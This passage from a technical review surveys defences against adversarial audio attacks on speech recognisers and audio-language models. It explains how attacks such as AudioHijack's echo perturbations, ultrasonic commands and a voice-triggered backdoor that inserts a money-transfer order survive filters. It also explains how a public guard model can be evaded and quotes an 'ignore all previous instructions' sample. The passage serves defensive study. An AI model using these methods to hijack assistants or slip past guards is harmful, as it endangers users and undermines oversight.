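Here $\ell$ is the recogniser's loss for the phrase. Whenever the attack succeeded, they lowered the limit $\varepsilon$ by a fifth and searched for a quieter version. The waveform's values range from −32,768 to 32,767. The table gives the largest change in each recording, averaged over the recordings.

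| Distortion | Largest change | Level below the speech | Area under the curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81 | 45 dB | |
| Filtering | 92 | 44 dB | 0.45 |
| Quantisation | 215 | 37 dB | 0.11 |
| Resampling | 342 | 33 dB | 0.31 |
| Linear predictive coding | 500 | 29 dB | 0.94 |
| Linear predictive coding, louder attack | 2,167 | 17 dB | 0.21 |
| Mel inversion | 500 | 29 dB | 0.97 |
| Mel inversion, louder attack | 2,461 | 15 dB | 0.48 |

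An area below 0.5 means the detector did worse than guessing, because the attack transcripts changed less under the distortion than the harmless ones. Against filtering, the attacker needed a perturbation only slightly louder than the one that fools an unprotected recogniser. Linear predictive coding and mel inversion were much harder to defeat. When the largest change was 500, no altered recording still produced the exact phrase after either distortion. The attacker could break both defences, but only with a clearly audible perturbation more than 25 times as large as the one that fools an unprotected recogniser.

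Hussain and colleagues attribute this strength partly to the task. A recogniser assigns text to every moment of the recording, so the attacker has to control the whole sequence twice. An attack on an audio-language model may need less control because it can succeed by determining only the opening of the answer. The adaptive test also covered only planted phrases, not universal perturbations, which were already harder to detect.

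### WaveGuard against AudioHijack

Chen and colleagues tested the same idea against AudioHijack with four of the distortions: quantisation, resampling, filtering and linear predictive coding. They had to replace WaveGuard's original indicator. An audio-language model can word the same answer in different ways, so a difference between two texts says little about an attack. Instead, they compared the model's predictions for the next token before and after the distortion. If $p_i$ and $q_i$ are the probabilities of token $i$ in the two cases, the symmetric divergence is

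$$D = \sum_i (p_i - q_i)\,\ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

If a distortion changes the probabilities of two possible tokens from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.6 and 0.4, the divergence is 0.54. If the probabilities stay the same, the divergence is zero.

With this indicator, the area under the curve was below 0.6 for all four distortions, little better than guessing. The result applies to an adapted version of WaveGuard, not the original detector, which works only on transcripts. The four distortions also did not include mel inversion, which did best in WaveGuard's own adaptive test.

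Chen and colleagues suggest two causes: the distortions may fail to remove the echo-like perturbation, or the token probabilities may be too unstable to serve as a signal. They did not separate the two, and they report detection scores without saying how often the hijack still worked after each distortion. In a related test, they hid part of the audio tokens instead of distorting the waveform, and the same kind of divergence gave an area of 0.71 to 0.85. The indicator therefore carries some information, so the distortions are more likely to be at least part of the problem.

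### Why an echo survives a filter

A filter works well against a perturbation at frequencies where the speech is quiet. If an attacker adds hiss at 7,000 hertz, a filter can remove it with little damage to the words. AudioHijack instead reshapes the carrier with an artificial echo, so its perturbation is strong at the same frequencies as the carrier.

An echo multiplies the strength of each frequency in the carrier, $X$, by some factor. Let $H_0$ be the factor for a natural echo and $H$ the factor for the attacker's version. A filter multiplies everything at that frequency by another factor, $F$. The perturbation's share of the filtered sound is then

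$$\frac{F\,(H-H_0)\,X}{F\,H_0\,X} = \frac{H}{H_0} - 1$$

Filtering leaves the attacker's perturbation with the same share of the sound at every frequency the filter keeps. If the perturbation makes up 3% of the sound at 1,000 hertz, turning that frequency down by half also halves the perturbation, so its share stays at 3%. Removing the frequency removes the speech at that frequency too. Resampling acts much like a filter, so the same holds for all frequencies that it keeps. AudioHijack uses a different echo for each fifth of a second, so the share stays only approximately the same where one stretch meets the next.

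The argument is weaker for the other two distortions, quantisation and linear predictive coding. Quantisation adds a rounding error to every number, and linear predictive coding keeps only the broad shape of the spectrum, so both should damage the perturbation to some extent. But an echo changes that broad shape, so linear predictive coding may preserve part of the attack.

A detector can't treat echo alone as suspicious, because people record many real meetings in echoing rooms. Echo-removal software would target the disguise more directly, though Chen and colleagues did not test any. It would have to remove the attacker's small departure from a natural echo, not just reduce the audible echo.

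### Removing sound that people cannot hear

Dompteur, which Eisenhofer, Schönherr and colleagues published in 2021, targets an older kind of attack on speech recognisers, which hides the perturbation under louder sounds that mask it for human listeners. Dompteur estimates which parts of a recording a person could not hear and deletes them, and the developers train the recogniser on sound processed in the same way. This is meant to force attackers into the audible range, where a listener might notice the perturbation. An attacker who knows the defence can still succeed, but only by adding audible noise.

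This work has influenced how attackers hide their signals. Chen and colleagues left masking out of their comparison of ways to disguise attacks because the Dompteur study had shown that simple filtering easily removes perturbations hidden this way.

Dompteur would probably remove little of AudioHijack's echo. Its filter, which is based on hearing thresholds, divides the sound into small cells of time and frequency and keeps or deletes each cell whole. Where the music in the meeting recording is loud, the filter keeps the cell, including a perturbation a thousand times weaker than the music. It would delete only the quiet cells, which hold little of the perturbation. No one appears to have tested Dompteur on AudioHijack, so this is an inference from how the two methods work.

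### Drowning the perturbation in noise

In *SpeechGuard*, Peri, Jayanthi and colleagues (2024) tested added noise as a defence for audio-language models that they had built around two published language models, Flan-T5 and Mistral. They attacked the models with audio jailbreaks, which were white-box perturbations computed separately for each recording of a harmful question. They counted only questions that the model had handled safely before the attack, and an attack succeeded if the new answer was both unsafe and relevant.

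The defence adds random noise to every recording. The table shows its effect, at a signal-to-noise ratio of 30 decibels, on attacks made without knowledge of the defence and on 100 harmless spoken questions.

| Model | Attack success, no noise | Attack success, 30 dB noise | Helpful answers, no noise | Helpful answers, 30 dB noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5 | 90.9% | 0.6% | 42% | 30% |
| Mistral | 93.8% | 1.5% | 79% | 71% |
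| Mistral with extra safety training | 93.9% | 2.2% | 81% | 69% |

Across all models and noise levels, attack success fell from over 90% to between 0% and 8%. The models also gave 8 to 12 fewer helpful answers in every 100, and 7 to 9 fewer even with noise at 60 decibels, a thousand times weaker. Peri and colleagues describe this loss as not significant, but a developer of a voice assistant might well consider it too much.

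Attacks regained most of their lost success rate when the attacker adapted to the defence. Peri and colleagues repeated the attack on the Flan-T5 model with noise at 24 decibels, this time including the noise in the search. After 50 optimisation steps, about 60% of the attacks had succeeded, compared with about 80% on the undefended model. At the limit of 100 steps, the rates were 68% and 91%, and they acknowledge that a longer search could succeed more often. They tested the adaptive attack only on this model and did not measure helpfulness at 24 decibels.

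The adaptive perturbation was also much louder, rising from 60 decibels below the speech to 10 decibels below, a 100,000-fold increase in power. This is an obstacle for auditory prompt injection, where the user might hear the perturbation, but not for jailbreaking.

The large drop in the table probably would not carry over to AudioHijack. Noise at 30 decibels has a thousand times the power of the perturbations in the original SpeechGuard attack, but only about the same power as AudioHijack's. Noise also does not remove a perturbation, and in the weighted-sum example it would leave the rise of 3.6 almost unchanged. It helps with real models because their response to a small change depends on the rest of the input, so a perturbation tuned to one exact recording may fail on a slightly different one. A perturbation already tuned to many different requests may be less sensitive to such differences.

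Added noise can also weaken a model's own safeguards. In another test, Peri and colleagues played SpeechGPT 158 harmful questions that it had handled safely. With only random noise added, it gave an unsafe and relevant answer to 20% to 22% of them in at least one of three tries. For the models in the table, the rates were between 1.7% and 7.3%. Developers who add noise as a defence should first check whether the noise alone causes unsafe answers.

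Feng and colleagues describe a more targeted 2025 variant by Jin and colleagues, which changes selected frequency bands to activate the model's own safety features while mostly preserving the meaning of the speech. This may help against requests for forbidden content, but an order to email next week's appointments contains little that would activate those features.

### Compression and noise reduction on an audio-language model

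In 2025, Sadasivan and colleagues tested three common kinds of audio processing as defences for Qwen2-Audio. The attack was noise they had designed to make the model write a wake phrase, and they tested it both as the original digital file and as a phone recording of it playing from a laptop's loudspeaker. The first defence changed the sampling rate. The second, spectral gating, suppresses parts of the sound that it classifies as background noise. The third, EnCodec, is a neural network that compresses sound into a small number of codes and rebuilds a waveform from them.

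| Processing | Attack success, digital file | Attack success, phone recording |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Sampling rate × 0.8 | 100% | 0% |
| Sampling rate × 0.6 | 0% | 0% |
| Noise reduction at 75% | 100% | 100% |
| Noise reduction at 100% | 70% | 0% |
| EnCodec, 24 kilobits per second | 50% | 0% |
| EnCodec, 12 kilobits per second or less | 0% | 0% |

Each rate comes from ten answers the model gave to the same signal. The phone recording was easier to neutralise, probably because the loudspeaker, room and microphone had already damaged the signal. The altered meeting recording is more like the digital file, on which mild processing often failed.

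EnCodec gave the best protection, but Sadasivan and colleagues had deliberately chosen processing that the attack was not prepared for. They argue that an attacker could prepare for it, citing their earlier observation that attack signals computed with random time shifts still worked when the sound was shifted, while signals computed without them failed. They did not run such an attack against EnCodec. EnCodec rounds its features to a fixed codebook, which makes the attacker's calculation harder, but Chen and colleagues got around the same obstacle in models with discrete audio tokens.

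The effect on ordinary use is also unknown, because Sadasivan and colleagues did not report how well Qwen2-Audio understood normal speech after each kind of processing. At low bit rates, EnCodec discards much of the detail, such as emotion or background sounds, that may have been a developer's reason for using an audio-language model.

### Rebuilding the sound with a diffusion model

Diffusion purification goes further than added noise, because a neural network afterwards tries to restore the clean recording. The defender first mixes the incoming sound $x'$ with random noise $\epsilon$:

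$$x_{t} = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\; x' + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\epsilon$$

The number $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from 1 towards 0 as the step $t$ rises. At $\bar\alpha_t = 0.99$, the speech keeps 99.5% of its amplitude, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, a hundred times the size of a perturbation that changes each number by 0.001. A diffusion model, trained to turn noisy sound into natural sound, then removes the noise step by step. Ideally, it restores the speech but not the perturbation, because natural recordings contain nothing like it.

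The value of $t$ sets how much noise is added. Too little leaves part of the perturbation in place, while too much masks the speech, so the diffusion model has to reconstruct it and may produce a fluent recording with a wrong word. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 is already about as loud as a person speaking quietly.

AudioPure, which Wu and colleagues published in 2023, adapted this method from images to sound. According to *De-AntiFake* (2025), it achieved the best results of its time in protecting models that recognise short spoken commands. Such a model chooses from a fixed list of words, so purification only has to preserve enough of the sound to tell those words apart. *De-AntiFake* notes that most purification methods address classification tasks like this. Purification has to preserve much more of the sound if a model is to summarise a meeting with several speakers.

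Recent work has mostly tried to improve how the amount of noise is chosen. *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) uses a detector to set the purification strength for each recording, so harmless sound needs less processing. *Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification* (2026) trains a network to add noise that helps the task, and makes the denoising step optional. These methods protect systems that judge whether a voice is fake or whose it is, so they do not show how purification would affect an audio-language model that gives open-ended answers.

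AudioHijack is particularly difficult for this approach because a diffusion model removes what sounds unnatural, and Chen and colleagues designed their perturbation to resemble the echo of a real room. A model trained on recordings from many rooms might restore such an echo along with the speech. The noise added during purification could still destroy the fine details that make the echo adversarial, and only a direct test can show which effect is stronger.

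### Several distortions at once

A perturbation that survives one distortion may fail under another, so some detectors combine several. *Noise Flooding for Detecting Audio Adversarial Examples Against Automatic Speech Recognition* (2018) added noise to five frequency bands of a recording and used the combined results to identify attacks. The method detected 93.5% of attacks with 91.8% precision. Precision would be much lower for an assistant that rarely receives adversarial audio.

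FraudWhistler, which Wang, Lu and colleagues presented in 2024, applies the principle to speaker recognition, the task of identifying a person by voice. It makes several distorted copies of a recording and measures how much the system's scores vary between them. A classifier then flags recordings whose variation falls outside the normal range it has learnt from harmless ones. The method suits speaker recognition because each copy yields a score for the same list of people. An assistant's answers are harder to compare, as the adapted version of WaveGuard showed.

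More distortions do not necessarily stop an attacker who knows what they are. Just as AudioHijack averages its loss over many sample requests, an attacker can average over a set $G$ of distortions as well:

$$\min_{\delta}\; \mathbb{E}_{g \sim G,\; c \sim \hat{C}}\big[\,L(M(g(x'), c),\, r)\,\big]$$

The same calculation applies if the defender picks a distortion at random for each recording. Hussain and colleagues note that attacks of this kind had already defeated sets of image transformations. The over-the-air attack on Qwen2-Audio used the same method so that its signal would still work when played in a real room.

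Each added distortion still narrows the attacker's options, because the perturbation has to work under all the distortions. This usually requires a louder signal, a longer carrier or more computing time. Distortions that damage a signal in different ways should help most. Filtering and resampling combine poorly against AudioHijack, because an echo survives both for the same reason. Mel inversion discards different information and would be a more useful addition, but how well it works against AudioHijack is unknown.

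### Ultrasonic commands and the microphone

Ultrasonic attacks require a different remedy, because the microphone itself creates the harmful sound. The attacker takes an ordinary spoken command $m(t)$ and uses it to vary the strength of a tone with a frequency $f$ too high for people to hear:

$$s(t) = \big(1 + m(t)\big)\cos(2\pi f t)$$

An ideal microphone would record only this inaudible signal. Real ones distort slightly, and add a small amount of the signal's square to their output. Squaring $s(t)$ gives

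$$s(t)^2 = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(1 + 2m(t) + m(t)^2\big)\big(1 + \cos(4\pi f t)\big)$$

The result includes $m(t)$ itself, now at ordinary speech frequencies, so the device records a command that nobody in the room heard. A software filter that removes ultrasound from the recording does not remove the command, which is no longer ultrasonic.

The most direct remedy is a microphone that blocks ultrasound before the distortion occurs. This does not impair speech recognition, because speech needs no frequencies that high, but a software update cannot add it to devices already in use. Software can instead check for the term $m(t)^2$, which leaves an unusual trace at low frequencies. An attacker who knows about this check can try to shape the signal to weaken the trace.

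In 2023, Xia, Chen and Xu presented NUIT (Near-Ultrasound Inaudible Trojan), an attack that doesn't require the attacker to bring any equipment into the room. It uses frequencies near the upper limit of hearing, which ordinary loudspeakers can play, so a video or a call can play the attack through a device's own loudspeaker to its microphone. Using headphones with a laptop or phone largely prevents this, because too little of their sound reaches the microphone, but this defence doesn't work for a smart speaker.

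None of these measures affects the altered meeting recording, because it reaches the assistant as a file rather than through a microphone. An ultrasonic command, by contrast, becomes ordinary speech inside the device, so a speech recogniser can transcribe it and a check on the transcript might catch it.

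## Defences that check the transcript or screen the request

Developers can screen recordings sent to an assistant by comparing several transcripts of the same recording, filtering a single transcript as text, or giving the sound to a guard model that blocks input it classifies as harmful. How much these checks help depends on whether the assistant acts on the transcript or on the sound.

### Comparing a part with the whole

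An attacker who plants a phrase usually computes the perturbation for one complete recording. If a defender cuts the recording short, the perturbation may no longer produce the same words. Yang, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Audio Adversarial Examples Using Temporal Dependency*, built a detector on this idea. It transcribes the first part of a recording on its own and compares the result, $S_k$, with an equally long beginning of the full transcript, $S_{\text{whole},k}$. The detector raises an alarm if the word error rate between them exceeds a threshold $t$:

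$$\mathrm{WER}(S_k,\, S_{\text{whole},k}) > t$$

The word error rate works like the character error rate, but counts words instead of letters. Suppose someone says "please read me the notes from Monday". The system transcribes the first half of the unaltered recording as "please read me the" with or without the rest, so the error rate is 0. In an altered version, the full transcript begins "open the front door", but the transcript of the first half alone becomes "please read me door". Three of the four words differ, so the error rate is 0.75.

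Yang and colleagues tested the detector on DeepSpeech with clips averaging about four seconds. The area under the curve was 0.930 on one speech dataset and 0.936 on another. On a different recogniser, the detector caught every song in which an earlier attack had hidden commands. They also designed adaptive attacks with full knowledge of the detector, and report that none got past it. That is a better record than most defences that work on the sound itself have, but it covers only the adaptive attacks they thought of.

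Yang and colleagues had less success with smoothing, which replaces each number in the waveform with the average or median of its neighbours. Median smoothing cut the success rate of an attack on a classifier of single spoken commands from 84% to 2.7%. It only partly repaired the transcripts of full sentences, reducing the errors in altered clips to 34% of their earlier level in one collection and 77% in the other. A developer could also use smoothing for detection by comparing the transcripts before and after it, as WaveGuard does with other distortions. However, the researchers found that the model became vulnerable again when the attacker took the smoothing into account.

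*Hear "No Evil", See "Kenansville"* (2019) exposed a weakness in comparing the transcripts of part and whole. Its attack removes components of the speech so that recognisers write the wrong words while people can still understand the speaker, but it doesn't plant a phrase. On 266 altered and 534 unaltered recordings, the detector's area under the curve was 0.527, hardly better than guessing. The test left out altered recordings for which Google's recogniser wrote nothing at all, about a fifth of the total. Including them would have lowered the detector's score further, because two empty transcripts agree perfectly.

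This is probably because the attack damages each stretch of speech separately. The first half is garbled in much the same way with or without the second, so the two transcripts are wrong but consistent. The same could happen with the short sounds that Ma and colleagues placed before speech to silence a model, because the first part of the recording contains the whole sound.

### Comparing different recognisers

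Comparing the transcript with one from a second recogniser gives a more independent check. The attacker has to make both recognisers write the same false words to plant a command without causing a disagreement, but a perturbation tuned to one often has little effect on the other.

Recordings altered to mislead one speech recogniser can also mislead others, but how often they do varies widely. *Hear "No Evil", See "Kenansville"* measured this for five recognisers. Recordings altered to mislead DeepSpeech also misled the other four 3% to 31% of the time. Recordings altered to mislead Google's model for telephone speech, the hardest of the five to fool, misled the others 42% to 87% of the time. An attacker therefore does best to prepare the signal on the hardest recogniser to fool that is available.

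These figures count any wrong transcript, but if two recognisers make different errors, comparing their transcripts would still raise an alarm. However, recognisers also produce different transcripts of harmless recordings with background noise, unusual names or strong accents. A developer who wants few false alarms has to tolerate some differences, so an attack that changes a single word, such as the amount in a payment, may not raise an alarm.

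In the meeting example, comparing recognisers would probably not detect the attack. The attacker targeted an audio-language model, so two ordinary recognisers should both transcribe the meeting correctly. The assistant does not act on either transcript, so their agreement does not show that it processed the speech in the same way.

The developer could instead ask the audio-language model for a transcript and compare it with the recogniser's. An intent-independent attack should also disrupt a transcription request, so the model's transcript might begin with the attacker's words while the recogniser's contains what people said. This follows from how the attacks work but still needs testing. An attacker who expected the check could train the signal not to affect transcription requests.

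### Filtering the transcript as text

A text filter classifies a transcript by its wording, as it would a typed message. *AudioGuard* (Kang, Fang and Li, 2026) describes a recent example in which the recogniser Whisper transcribes the speech and a small language model then labels the text as safe or assigns it to a category such as fraud, harassment or misinformation.

Unlike typed text, transcripts contain recognition errors and often lack punctuation. To account for this, Kang and colleagues converted the filter's training texts into synthetic speech and transcribed the result. The filter correctly classified 93.6% of the spoken clips in their own benchmark. This suggests that a text filter can be quite accurate at recognising forbidden content in clear speech.

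Some harmful sounds, such as gunfire and cries of distress, contain no words to filter. Kang and colleagues mention these, as well as sentences that are acceptable in one voice but not in another, such as a false claim in the cloned voice of a public figure.

An audio-language model's behaviour can also change while the wording stays the same. Feng and colleagues say that attacks on the waveform usually preserve the content of the transcript. In some tests, they varied the tempo, pitch, noise and echo of harmful requests without rewriting the words. Ten audio-language models gave unsafe answers to 7.1% of the original recordings. The rate was 22.3% when an attack counted as successful if any of 20 variants produced an unsafe answer. Some of this increase may come from having more tries, but a transcript filter would have received much the same words each time.

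This evidence is indirect because it concerns jailbreaks and ordinary sound processing rather than AudioHijack's optimised echo. A direct test would transcribe recordings that hijack a model and count how many transcripts a filter flags. In the meeting example, the filter would receive a discussion of work and a request for a summary, neither of which contains anything to flag.

In a cascaded system, the language model receives only text, so a planted command has to appear in the transcript, where a filter can examine it. But a command to email some appointments or pay a bill is worded like a legitimate request, so a filter strict enough to block it would also block the user's own emails and payments.

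### A recogniser that adds a command

The clearest evidence of this problem is a backdoor attack on the recogniser itself. A backdoor is a hidden rule that an attacker trains into a model, so that a particular trigger produces the attacker's chosen output while the model otherwise works normally. Earlier audio backdoors usually required the attacker to add a trigger sound to the input, but *You Are the Trigger* (Krčo, Dodd and colleagues, 2026) uses the victim's own voice as the trigger.

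The attacker needs access to the model while someone is adapting it to a new use, for instance as an insider or a dishonest supplier. After that, the attacker doesn't need to alter the victim's recordings, because the backdoor works whenever the victim speaks, whatever they say.

Krčo and colleagues train the backdoor in two phases. First, they train the recogniser to transcribe speech and identify the speaker at the same time, by minimising

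$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{transcription}} + 0.3\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{speaker}}$$

This makes information about the speaker easier for the model to use. In the second phase, the model receives recordings of the victim paired with falsified transcripts, and recordings of other people paired with normal ones. Two minutes of the victim's real speech and 18 minutes of speech from a voice-cloning program were enough.

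In the most damaging version, the falsified transcripts end with an instruction to transfer 5,000 dollars. A compromised Whisper model added this instruction to the transcripts of 93.2% of new recordings of the victim, the actor Judi Dench, and 1.7% of recordings of other people. Krčo and colleagues then passed transcripts containing the instruction to language models that could operate a simulated bank account. They also tested a compromised audio-language model, Qwen2.5-Omni, as the recogniser, and it added the instruction to the transcripts of 77.4% of the victim's recordings.

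| Language model acting on the transcript | Transfers made, Whisper transcripts | Transfers made, Qwen2.5-Omni transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 57.3% | 94.8% |
| Claude Haiku | 47.9% | 48.9% |
| Claude Sonnet | 70.8% | 70.8% |
| Claude Opus | 82.3% | 76.0% |

The table's percentages cover only transcripts to which the recogniser had already added the instruction. If the tested transcripts were typical, the full chain would succeed on about 0.932 × 0.823 = 77% of the victim's recordings for Whisper and Claude Opus. The results are rough because each is based on at most 96 transcripts. For GPT-4o with Whisper, they also varied greatly between training runs. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may respond differently.

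The language models had little basis for refusing, because the transfer order arrived as part of the user's own message and the models' task included making transfers. In a log of the conversation, the user would appear to have asked for the payment, and only someone who listened to the recording could tell otherwise. Checking the speaker's identity would not help, because the voice is the user's.

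The attack is less reliable with other victims. A backdoor meant to make Whisper replace the whole transcript with a fixed phrase worked on 90.2% of Dench's recordings but only 50% to 68% of those of four other actors. A subtler version, which reversed the meaning of a sentence by adding or removing "not", succeeded in only 35% of the cases where such a change was possible, and made the recogniser noticeably worse on ordinary speech.

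Defences that process the audio have no perturbation to remove here. The fixed-phrase backdoor still worked on 81.4% of Dench's recordings with noise 10 decibels below the speech, and on 83.5% with moderate echo. Restricting the audio to the frequency range of a telephone line lowered the rate to 53.2%, though results varied widely between training runs.

Krčo and colleagues also tried disguising the speaker's voice before transcription, which reduced the success rate against Whisper to at most 7.3% for two of the other actors. The rate rose to between 53% and 99% when the attacker had included disguised voices in the training. Further training on clean speech worked better, leaving the backdoor active in at most 2.3% of the same two actors' recordings on Whisper, even when the new data did not include the victim. On Qwen2.5-Omni, the result depended on the data. One collection of clean speech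 lowered the rate only from 50.9% to 45.7% for one of the two actors.

The best use of transcript comparison in this case may be to add a second recogniser from an unrelated supplier. It would transcribe what the victim said, while the first recogniser's transcript would contain an entire extra sentence, which is much easier to spot than a disputed word. Comparing transcripts of part of the recording and the whole recording might also work, because the compromised recogniser should add its instruction to the end of the partial transcript, at a point where the full transcript continues with the victim's speech. Krčo and colleagues tested neither comparison. Antipov (2026), in *Вы сказали «привет», а ИИ услышал «переведи $5000»*, a news report on the study, relays advice to confirm risky actions through a separate channel, which would work even if every transcript were false.

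### Guard models that process the sound

A guard model can classify the sound directly and so avoid depending on a transcript. VoiceSHIELD-Small, which Ranjan, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *VoiceSHIELD-Small*, present as a fast guard for voice assistants, reuses the encoder of a small Whisper model. The encoder turns 30 seconds of sound into 1,500 feature vectors $e_t$, and the guard averages them:

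$$h = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} e_t$$

A classifier then estimates from $h$ how likely the recording is to be malicious. Only this classifier needs training, and it is tiny compared with the Whisper model.

VoiceSHIELD classified 99.16% of 947 test clips correctly. It missed 7 of 300 malicious clips (2.33%) and wrongly flagged 1 of 647 harmless ones (0.15%). Another table in the paper gives the miss rate as 2.00% at the same threshold. Classification took 90 to 120 milliseconds on a mid-range graphics processor. Ranjan and colleagues put the delay of a separate recogniser and text filter at 250 to 320 milliseconds. Classification and transcription with VoiceSHIELD together take 280 to 350 milliseconds on the mid-range processor, so a developer who also waits for the transcript loses most of this advantage.

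The test was fairly easy. Actors recorded every clip in English in a studio. The harmless clips included requests for the weather or a timer, and the malicious ones included orders to ignore all previous instructions or reveal a password. The two groups differ so much in wording that a guard can separate them without detecting an attack hidden in the sound. The guard was also sensitive to recording conditions. Four of the seven malicious clips it missed had loud background noise. Ranjan and colleagues recommend using it only as one layer among several.

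Averaging also dilutes short events. A two-second command in a 30-second recording contributes about 100 of the 1,500 vectors, or 7% of the average. An attacker can place a brief command in a long, otherwise harmless recording, although Ranjan and colleagues consider averaging an advantage because it emphasises patterns that last throughout an utterance. The guard also trims its input to 30 seconds, so a developer would have to divide an hour-long meeting into at least 120 pieces, each with its own chance of a false alarm.

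AudioGuard uses a classifier to score the waveform for features such as a child's voice, a celebrity's voice or gunfire, and the text filter to score the words. Rules then combine the scores. For example, a rule might block a recording if the score for a public figure's voice is at least 0.8 and the score for misinformation is at least 0.7, so a high voice score alone would not trigger it.

Kang and colleagues compared AudioGuard with general audio-language models instructed to act as guards. They counted a judgement as correct only if it was right about both the sound and the words.

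| Guard | Speech | Sounds without speech | Average over seven test sets | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AudioGuard | 83.2% | 87.6% | 87.1% | 1.4 s |
| Gemini 3 | 35.7% | 74.9% | 74.0% | 3.2 s |
| GPT-Audio | 28.9% | 72.0% | 67.2% | 2.5 s |

The large gap on speech comes mainly from judging the voices. Gemini 3 still scored 35.7% when Kang and colleagues ignored the words and counted only its judgement of the sound. The comparison also favours AudioGuard because its developers wrote the categories and built the speech and non-speech tests. On four outside collections, its lead over the better of the two rivals was a smaller 1 to 6 percentage points. The delays are not directly comparable because AudioGuard ran on a local processor and the commercial models ran over the internet.

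Another guard, SALMONN-Guard, examines sound and text together. According to Feng and colleagues, it is a fine-tuned multimodal model that filters harmful combinations of the two and writes prompts that lead the protected model to refuse. This could help when neither the sound nor the text is harmful alone, but it doesn't establish whether the user wanted an action that looks harmless in both.

A guard that processes sound is itself open to adversarial audio. VoiceSHIELD is publicly available, so an attacker can read its parameters and search for a perturbation that controls the assistant while keeping the guard's estimate, $p_{\text{mal}}$, low:

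$$\min_{\delta}\; \mathbb{E}_{c \sim \hat{C}}\big[\,L(M(x', c),\, r)\,\big] + \lambda\, p_{\text{mal}}(x')$$

The number $\lambda$ sets how much weight the attacker gives to evading the guard. The "adversarial" clips that Ranjan and colleagues describe have unusual intonation or background noise, so the reported accuracy does not measure how well the guard would withstand such a search. Keeping the guard private would make it harder to evade this way.

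### Two defences on ten models

Feng and colleagues tested VoiceSHIELD on attacks that its developers had not chosen. They converted 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests from JailbreakBench, a public collection, into synthetic speech and played them to ten open-source audio-language models. For comparison, they tested a defensive prompt, which adds safety instructions to the model's standing instructions. A language model judged the answers.

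The attacks included reading a known type of jailbreak text aloud, presenting the request as fiction or role play, and surrounding it with harmless content. In two other attacks, the attacker made 20 variants of the recording and succeeded if any of them worked. The first varied the speaking style, including accent, emotion, age, speed and language, and the second varied features of the signal, such as pitch or echo.

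| | No defence | VoiceSHIELD | Defensive prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request, unaltered | 0.071 | 0.044 | 0.003 |
| Jailbreak text read aloud | 0.176 | 0.004 | 0.073 |
| Fiction or role play | 0.376 | 0.162 | 0.097 |
| Surrounded by harmless content | 0.165 | 0.152 | 0.093 |
| Varied speaking style | 0.458 | 0.441 | 0.098 |
| Varied signal | 0.223 | 0.189 | 0.022 |
| **Average attack success rate** | **0.245** | **0.165** | **0.064** |
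| **Harmless requests refused** | **0.171** | **0.307** | **0.461** |

The published averages include the unaltered requests. The averages for the five attacks alone are 0.280 without a defence, 0.190 with VoiceSHIELD and 0.077 with the prompt.

VoiceSHIELD stopped nearly all the jailbreak texts, which tend to resemble the malicious clips in its training data. It had almost no effect on attacks that varied the speaking style, perhaps partly because these included other languages and VoiceSHIELD was trained only on English. It also did little against requests surrounded by harmless content, as one would expect from a guard that averages over the whole recording.

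Feng and colleagues found that the guard was about as fast as Ranjan and colleagues had reported, but less accurate. It took 136 milliseconds per request, close to the developers' 90 to 120. But refusals of harmless requests rose by 13.6 percentage points, while the developers had measured a false positive rate of 0.15%. If the guard flagged harmless requests regardless of whether the model would have answered them, it must have flagged about 16% to cause that rise. JailbreakBench's harmless requests cover the same subjects as its harmful ones, so they are much easier to mistake for attacks than a question about the weather. Most users would probably see fewer refusals than in this test, but more than the developers' figure suggests.

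The defensive prompt gave much better protection than VoiceSHIELD, but it also made the models refuse almost half of the harmless requests. Without a defence, all ten models answered the same 23 of the 200 requests. That number fell to 14 with VoiceSHIELD and to 2 with the prompt. Feng and colleagues recorded shorter average response times with the prompt, mainly because the answers and refusals were shorter.

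Producing and trying 20 speaking styles took about 75 seconds per request, compared with 12 seconds for the fictional framing. A limit on repeated attempts would therefore hinder the strongest attack in the table, but not one that succeeds on its first try.

These results apply only in part to auditory prompt injection, because Feng and colleagues tested audio jailbreaks. The guard and the prompt are meant to recognise forbidden requests, but the command in the meeting recording breaks no content rule, and no one speaks it aloud. The tests also included no perturbations optimised with white-box access, so the success rates of 0.165 and 0.064 are weak evidence about AudioHijack. The refusals of harmless requests are more relevant, because users face the same guard or prompt whichever kind of attack the developer wanted to stop.

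## Defences inside the language model

If the screening in front of an assistant misses the altered meeting recording, the audio-language model is the next place to stop the attack. Chen and colleagues tried four such defences against AudioHijack. They warned the model in its prompt, asked it to check its own answer, measured how its output probabilities changed when part of the audio was hidden, and measured its attention. Other researchers alter the model's internal computation or retrain it, but they tested these methods on audio jailbreaks. Refusing is the right response to a jailbreak, but a user whose recording contains an injected attack still wants the summary.

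### A warning in the prompt

In their prompt, Chen and colleagues explain that adversarial audio can contain hidden instructions and give two sample exchanges. In the harmless one, the user asks which language a speaker is using, and the assistant answers Spanish. In the other, the user asks for a transcript, and the assistant agrees, then writes an order to delete all emails. They end the prompt by telling the model to ignore any injected instructions.

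On Voxtral-Mini, the warning lowered the attack success rate by less than 0.07 for every kind of misbehaviour except false refusals and malicious links. Links may be easier to disrupt because a single wrong character makes them useless. Chen and colleagues tested the warning against signals computed for the unprotected model. An attacker who expects a warning can include similar text when searching for a signal, so these small reductions are probably the most this prompt would achieve.

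The warning tells the model to ignore injected instructions, but AudioHijack works by controlling the opening of the answer, so its audio contains no instruction that the model could recognise. The search also selects signals that work alongside many different texts, so they may still work when a warning is added.

The prompt's wording may have contributed. Its second example shows a hijacked answer but not the transcript that the assistant should have written. Language models tend to imitate sample exchanges, so an example of the correct behaviour might work better. A defensive prompt was much more effective against the jailbreaks that Feng and colleagues tested, probably because those contain a forbidden request that the model can recognise.

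### Asking the model to check its own answer

In the self-check, the model receives the user's instruction and the assistant's response and predicts whether the response reflects injected commands. The check caught 28% of attacks and wrongly flagged 4% of harmless responses.

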